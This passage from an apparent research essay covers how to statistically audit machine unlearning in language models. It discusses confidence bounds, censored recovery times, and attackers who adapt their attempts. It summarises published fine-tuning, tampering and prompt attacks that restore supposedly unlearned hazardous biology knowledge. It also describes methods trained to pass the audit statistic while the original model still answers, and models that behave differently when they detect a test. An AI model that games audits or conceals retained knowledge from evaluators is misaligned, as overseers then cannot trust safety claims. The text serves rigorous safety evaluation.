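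The scores can also support a tighter bound if the auditor assumes they follow a normal distribution. If the threshold then lies at least 3.3 standard deviations above the average of 20 runs, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than 1% of runs would reach it. The zero-failure formula requires 299 runs for the same claim. Assuming normality is risky for fine-tuning, because a model might regain nothing with most seeds and nearly everything with a few. Twenty runs could easily miss those few seeds, and the similar scores would give false reassurance. An auditor should report this bound only alongside the zero-failure bound.

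Plotting scores against fine-tuning steps avoids both the threshold and the assumption. Zloczower and colleagues measured harmfulness and general capability at 21 points in each run, and compared each curve with that of an undefended model under the same attack. In some runs harmfulness rose only as capability fell, so the attacker ended up with a less capable model. A single yes-or-no result at the end of the run would have hidden this. An auditor with 20 runs should show the highest curve as well as the average, since an attacker can keep the best result and discard the others.

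An unlearning audit also needs the fine-tuning curve of a model that was never trained on the forget set. Deeb and Roger point out that the number of steps to recovery has no obvious baseline. If an unlearned model regains the facts after 400 steps, the knowledge may have been hidden, or 400 steps may be what it takes to learn those facts from scratch. Running the same fine-tuning on the comparison model can help separate these cases. If that model also needs about 400 steps, the fine-tuning probably taught the unlearned model the facts again. If it needs 4,000, the unlearned model probably kept much of the knowledge it was supposed to lose.

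### Treating the recovery budget as a censored observation

Another way to keep the information is to record how many steps each run needed to reach the threshold. If a run stops at 1,000 steps without a recovery, its recovery budget is unknown but greater than 1,000 steps. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Survival times in medical research are censored in the same way when a study ends while some patients are still alive.

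Suppose three of 20 runs recover the knowledge, after 400, 650 and 900 steps, and the other 17 are censored because they reach the limit of 1,000 without recovering it. Averaging only the three successes gives 650 steps, which is too low. Counting the other 17 as if they had recovered at 1,000 gives 948, which is still too low. The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of runs that have not yet recovered the knowledge. It falls to 95% at 400 steps, 90% at 650 and 85% at 900, and ends at 1,000 because no run went further.

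When every run is censored, this approach gives a bound for each budget. At a given number of steps, only the runs that lasted at least that long count as failed attempts. Suppose the auditor decides in advance to stop ten runs at 100 steps, six at 500 and four at 2,000, and none recovers the knowledge:

| Attacker's budget | Runs that lasted this long | 95% bound on recovery within the budget |
|---|---|---|
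| 100 steps | 20 | 14% |
| 500 steps | 10 | 26% |
| 2,000 steps | 4 | 53% |
| More than 2,000 steps | 0 | none |

The auditor has to check the score at regular intervals and count a recovery at any check, because a model can regain a fact and lose it again as training continues. The learning rate should also stay constant. Many training schedules gradually lower it to zero by the last planned step, so the first 100 steps of a 2,000-step run are not the same attack as a complete 100-step run.

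Bounding the chance of recovery in runs longer than any tried requires an assumption about how that chance changes during training. The simplest assumption is that the chance per step stays constant. Twenty clean runs of 100 steps then count as 2,000 clean steps, and the upper bound for a run of 1,000 steps is 1 − √0.05, or 78%. But the effects of training accumulate, so a model that has not recovered after 900 steps may be much closer to recovery than it was at the start. If the chance per step grows in proportion to the steps already taken, the same 20 runs give a bound above 99.9999% for 1,000 steps.

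The auditor could have used the same 2,000 steps for two runs of 1,000. Two failures would also give a bound of 78%, without assuming anything about the shape of the curve. Two long runs are therefore better evidence than 20 short ones for a claim about attackers who can run 1,000 steps.

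## Attacks that are chosen, not drawn at random

An auditor can draw questions or fine-tuning settings at random, but real attackers pick the ones they think will work. Statistical tests of safety equipment rarely face this problem. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) lists the assumptions behind such tests in the international standard IEC 61508, including that test demands follow the same distribution as demands in operation. The events that trigger a reactor's shutdown software, such as a pump failure or a loss of coolant, are not chosen because the software handles them badly. Engineers can list these events and estimate how often each happens.

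Attackers search for attacks that work, so their attempts may not be exchangeable with the auditor's. They learn from their failures, and once they find a successful attack, they can keep using it. There may also be no population of attacks to sample from, and the developer may have trained the model against the attacks in the test.

### No list of attacks is a random sample

Testers usually take their attacks from published papers. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used 11 attacks, which they chose for their prominence and variety. Five work through prompts, and six tamper with the model's weights or internal activity. The targets were versions of Llama 3 8B that eight unlearning methods had altered to forget hazardous biology. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores about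 25%, for the original model and five of the methods:

| Model | No attack | Best of five prompt attacks | Best of six tampering attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |

Against RR, RepNoise and PB&J, the best prompt attack gained at most two points. An auditor who had only the prompt attacks and counted a ten-point gain as a recovery would have reported no successes in five attempts. For that result, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 45% on the attack success rate. The bound would mean nothing here, because the five attacks were not a random sample from a larger population. The tampering attacks, which this auditor did not have, restored most of the lost accuracy.

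A longer list of failed attacks may add less evidence than its length suggests, because many attacks exploit the same weaknesses. Che and colleagues found that three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well their 11 attacks worked across 65 models. If 11 failed attacks amount to about three different ones, the upper bound rises from 24% to 63%, and even that bound assumes the three were drawn at random.

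To sample real attacks, an auditor would need a record of what attackers do. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur compared two public sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 requests from real users. The test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the requests. But the requests represent ordinary use, so the test prompts might still be close to what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

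### Training against the test

Reisizadeh and colleagues designed their unlearning method, RULE, to reduce leaks over repeated samples. After a round of ordinary unlearning, they sample several answers from the model to each question about the forget set. They use a scorer to pick out the answers that leak, add those answers to the material the model must forget, and run another round of unlearning. They repeat this cycle several times, then evaluate the finished model by sampling answers and looking for leaks.

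Training away the leaks that a test finds is a sensible way to remove them. If the developer then repeats the test, the resulting bound is valid for the questions in it, because the answers are new random draws. But those questions no longer represent the ones that the training did not cover. Suppose 10% of all possible questions about a forget set always leak. A developer draws 400 at random, trains away the roughly 40 leaks, and then finds no recovery in the same 400. The formula for randomly drawn questions gives an upper bound of 0.75%. If the training fixed only those 400 questions, the true rate is still about 10%, and a fresh sample of 400 would contain about 40 that leak.

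RULE did much worse on MUSE-News, where the forget set consists of news articles and the training questions had to be generated in an extra step. The average leakage score for the most revealing of 16 answers was 0.50, compared with 0.011 on TOFU. The two tests also used different models, scorers and versions of RULE, so the source of the training questions may explain only part of the gap.

In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) train on the audit statistic itself. This statistic, the gap, measures how much less probable an answer has become since unlearning. A provider can show a user that the gap is large for the data the user wanted deleted and small for other data. Some unlearning methods produce no such difference, so they add a training stage, GapWiden, that creates it. For three methods that had failed the audit, GapWiden raised the score by more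 than 0.30 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

Tiwary and colleagues say openly that they construct this evidence deliberately. After such training, though, a good score mainly shows that the training worked. In their full system, the original model still drafts every answer, and a filter rejects the drafts that the statistic flags. The forgotten data would pass the audit even though the system still used a model that had learned them.

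### Attackers who learn from failure

Real attackers change their approach when an attempt fails, and some automated tests imitate this. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) describes a test with eight sets of prompt attacks, in which software rewrites each failed attack and tries again. A success is more likely on the 90th attempt than on the first, because the software has had 89 replies to learn from. The attempts are therefore not exchangeable, since exchangeable attempts would be equally likely to succeed at either position.

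Kaur concludes that an expert who sends a hundred probes, basing each on the last reply, has run one trial. If every probe fails, counting the whole campaign as one trial gives a 95% confidence bound of 95%, about 32 times the 3% bound from counting the probes as a hundred independent trials. The ratio grows with more campaigns. If ten campaigns of a hundred probes all fail, the bound is 26% when counting campaigns and 0.3% when counting probes. Kaur considers counting probes as independent trials the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the formula in their own favor.

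The figures of 3% and 95% are compatible, because a 3% chance of success per probe gives about a 95% chance of at least one success over a hundred probes. The 3% is a valid bound on the average chance per probe during that campaign, but not on the attacker's chance of getting the knowledge out, which is what a developer usually wants to know.

The 3% also does not apply to the next probe. If the probes were independent draws, the 101st would have the same chance of success as the others. But an attacker who has used a hundred probes to learn where the model is weak may have a much better chance on the 101st, and we cannot tell how much better from the earlier failures.

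### The best attack, not the average one

Suppose an auditor draws 299 attacks at random from a defined population, and all of them fail. The average success rate in that population is then at most 1%, with 95% confidence. But one attack in a hundred might work every time while the others never work. Someone trying attacks at random would need about a hundred attempts to find it, and could then reuse it. If that person published it, nobody else would have to search. Che and colleagues looked for universal attacks, which work whatever the question, so a single discovery could expose a whole forget set.

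A clean test under one distribution of prompts places no upper bound on harm under another. Kaur's extreme case, in which the test almost never draws the prompts that cause harm in real use, proves this. Let *Q* be the distribution of prompts in the test, *P* the distribution in real use, and *A* the set of all prompts that produce harm. The harm rate is then *Q*(*A*) in the test and *P*(*A*) in use. Nothing in the test data links the two rates, so *Q*(*A*) can be arbitrarily close to 0 while *P*(*A*) is arbitrarily close to 1.

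If each test prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of coming from *A*, for example, a test of 80,000 prompts would reveal no harm 92% of the time, even if 99.9% of real prompts came from *A*. A test of any size will probably miss *A* if *Q*(*A*) is small enough.

A bound on real use therefore needs an assumption that links *P* to *Q*. One such assumption is that no prompt is more than ten times as common in use as in the test. The harm rate in use is then at most ten times the rate in the test, so 400 clean random prompts would limit it to 7.5%. The assumption might be defensible for ordinary users, but it fails for an attacker who sends one effective prompt repeatedly, because that prompt could be millions of times as common in the attacker's messages as in the test.

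### Methods that later attacks defeated

RMU's developers reported that it withstood some attacks but that fine-tuning could undo it. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, then adapted attacks to the way RMU works. Unlearning had lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 64% to 30%, and four of their five approaches raised it to between 54% and 65%. One of the four used only prompts and modified an attack that earlier researchers had found ineffective against RMU.

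Łucki and colleagues warn that the noise RMU adds to a model's internal activity can make a standard attack fail while the knowledge is still there. Repeating that attack a thousand times would have lowered the upper bound without revealing that the knowledge remained. They argue that testers have to adapt their attacks to the defense, as computer security researchers have long done. A July 2026 survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, still describes their study as the most comprehensive adversarial evaluation of leading unlearning methods.

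Che and colleagues later found a similar pattern when they tested eight methods, none of which resisted every attack. TAR came closest, but it damaged the model's general abilities so badly that its resistance meant little.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested SAM, which was designed to resist relearning. After unlearning with SAM, the model scored 0.0 for reciting the forgotten news articles, compared with 56.3 for the original model. Brief fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set raised the score to 41.3.

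Two other methods in the same test ended at 73.2 and 78.9, well above the original model, so the fine-tuning probably taught the models some of the text again. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) raises this problem for attacks in general. SAM's rise to 41.3 therefore shows that the method did not prevent relearning, but not how much knowledge had remained after unlearning.

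These cases are not a random sample either, because researchers tend to attack prominent methods and to publish attacks that work. We therefore can't use them to estimate how often apparently robust methods fail. They do show that a method that has resisted earlier attacks can still fail against a different kind. Newer designs may hold up better. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model whose developers can switch off its knowledge of the Harry Potter books. With that knowledge switched off, the model revealed no more of the text under one automated prompt attack than a model retrained without the books. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one family of attacks.

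### Drawing attacks from a stated generator

An auditor can restore random sampling by defining the population of attacks and drawing from it. For instance, the auditor could choose one program that writes attack prompts, publish its settings and draw 400 prompts from it with new random seeds. If all 400 fail, the average success rate of prompts from that program is at most 0.75%, with 95% confidence. This bound is valid because the auditor controls the randomness, but it covers only that program, and another might write better attacks. The developer must not see the prompts before the test.

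In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) test unlearning methods by randomly choosing, in each run, which batches of data a model will learn and then unlearn. The auditor examines the unlearned model and guesses which batches they were. If the guesses are right more often than chance allows over many independent runs, the unlearning left traces. They compute a lower bound on ε from the number of correct guesses, where ε measures how far an unlearned model can differ statistically from a retrained one.

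The experiments covered image classification and Shakespeare's text. Methods with a mathematical guarantee had very low lower bounds on ε, consistent with their proofs. Methods without one often had lower bounds above 50. At ε = 50, some results could be e⁵⁰ times as likely with the unlearned model as with a retrained one, which is no protection in practice.

A low result in this audit does not prove that unlearning worked, because a better guesser might succeed. The mathematical guarantees are stronger here because they limit what any test of the unlearned model could detect, including tests not yet invented. But Sarmasarkar and colleagues point out that most such proofs apply only to training problems simpler than those of deep neural networks. Developers of large language models therefore usually have to rely on attacks.

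### Fresh attackers and held-out families

An auditor can bound the success rate of attackers who learn by repeating whole campaigns. Kaur requires each campaign to start from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and no information from earlier campaigns. Twenty failed campaigns then give a 95% bound of 14%, the same as 20 failed fine-tuning runs. The auditor has to report how they recruited the attackers, how much time and access each one had, and when a campaign ended. Automated attacks are easier to repeat, but new seeds only vary what one program does, so the bound applies only to that program.

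Failed campaigns are weak evidence, however, if the procedure succeeds almost as often on safe models as on unsafe ones. In an illustration by Kaur with success rates of 90% on unsafe models and 85% on safe ones, five failed campaigns multiply the odds that the model is safe by 7.6. With rates of 90% and 10%, a single failure multiplies them by nine. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, describes a real class of attacks with this problem, which are so powerful that they cannot reliably audit unlearning.

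The results of different campaigns can also be dependent because of the model itself, even if each campaign uses fresh attackers. Some models behave differently when they detect a test. If a model withheld the knowledge whenever it detected one, every campaign would fail for the same reason, and a hundred failures would provide little more evidence than one.

Another check is to hold out some families of attack, so that neither the developer nor the main test uses them, and see whether the results carry over to them. Che and colleagues did this when comparing fine-tuning with prompt attacks. On 64 of 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of five prompt attacks. They then tried a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the team had never seen. Fine-tuning recovered at least as much as it did on 60 of the 65 models.

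This suggests that if fine-tuning fails to recover the knowledge, prompts will probably fail too. Five exceptions in 65 don't justify a confidence bound, because almost all the models were snapshots from eight training runs on the same Llama model. For the same reason, Che and colleagues decline to apply formal tests to such comparisons.

Other results show poor transfer between families. Qian and colleagues asked about forgotten facts indirectly, through six kinds of reasoning. A model may no longer give a person's nationality, for example, but still name the continent their country is on. With one unlearning method, accuracy fell by 63.5% on questions that follow a chain of facts, but by only 27.6% on questions that reason backward from a false conclusion. The kind of question that recovered the most knowledge also varied between unlearning methods, so an auditor could not rely on just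 one kind.

Training against one family of attacks may also give little protection against another. Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, PARS, trains a model to defeat probes, which are small decoders used to read the forgotten facts from the model's internal activity. When they sampled 64 answers per question on TOFU, the PARS model still leaked on 73.7% of questions, compared with 75.9% for an ordinary method. Lucky guesses alone produced about 57% in the same group's earlier test of a retrained model. PARS did help against relearning on the news articles, where the recitation score rose to 26.8, compared with 41.3 for SAM.

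Even if every held-out family failed to recover anything, the sample would be small. If six families were random draws from all possible families and all six failed, the upper bound on the share of families that work would be 39%.

### When the mix of attacks is unknown

An auditor may know the families that attackers are likely to use but not how often they will use each one. Suppose the auditor makes 1,000 random attempts from each of four families and 10 from a fifth, and all 4,010 fail. Pooling the attempts gives a 95% upper bound of 0.075% on the success rate. That bound applies only if real attackers use the five families in the same proportions as the test, with about one attack in 400 coming from the fifth.

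If the proportions are unknown, the bound is 26%, which is the bound for 10 failures. Let *p*₁ to *p*₅ be the success rates of the families and *w*₁ to *w*₅ the shares in which attackers use them. The overall rate is

*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*₅*p*₅,

and an average like this is never higher than the highest of the five rates. If the highest rate were above 26%, the family with that rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record, even with only 10 attempts. The auditor can therefore exclude any overall rate above 26%, whatever the shares. No lower bound is possible without more information, because attackers might use only the fifth family.

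Bishop and Povyakalo found the same rule for systems built from several software components. If the system fails whenever any component fails, the component with the fewest tests determines the bound. They use the rule of three, which gives 30% for 10 tests, and show that the exact answer cannot be below 26%. Their calculation uses the worst possible pattern of failures, so they do not need to assume that the components fail independently.

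They advise dividing the tests equally for such a system. With 802 failed attempts from each of the five families, the total is still 4,010, but the bound for an unknown mix falls from 26% to 0.37%. Knowing the mix would also lower the bound. If the fifth family made up exactly 1% of attacks, the original, uneven test would give a bound of about 0.26%. But attackers who learn that this family works will use it more often, so past proportions are a poor guide.

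Auditors should therefore report results by attack family. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' unlearning method, BLADE, weakened under relearning, but they describe it as resilient to four types of attack that only require querying the model. If auditors have tried no attacks from a family, the upper bound on its success rate is 100%, and so is the bound for any unknown mix of attacks that might include that family.
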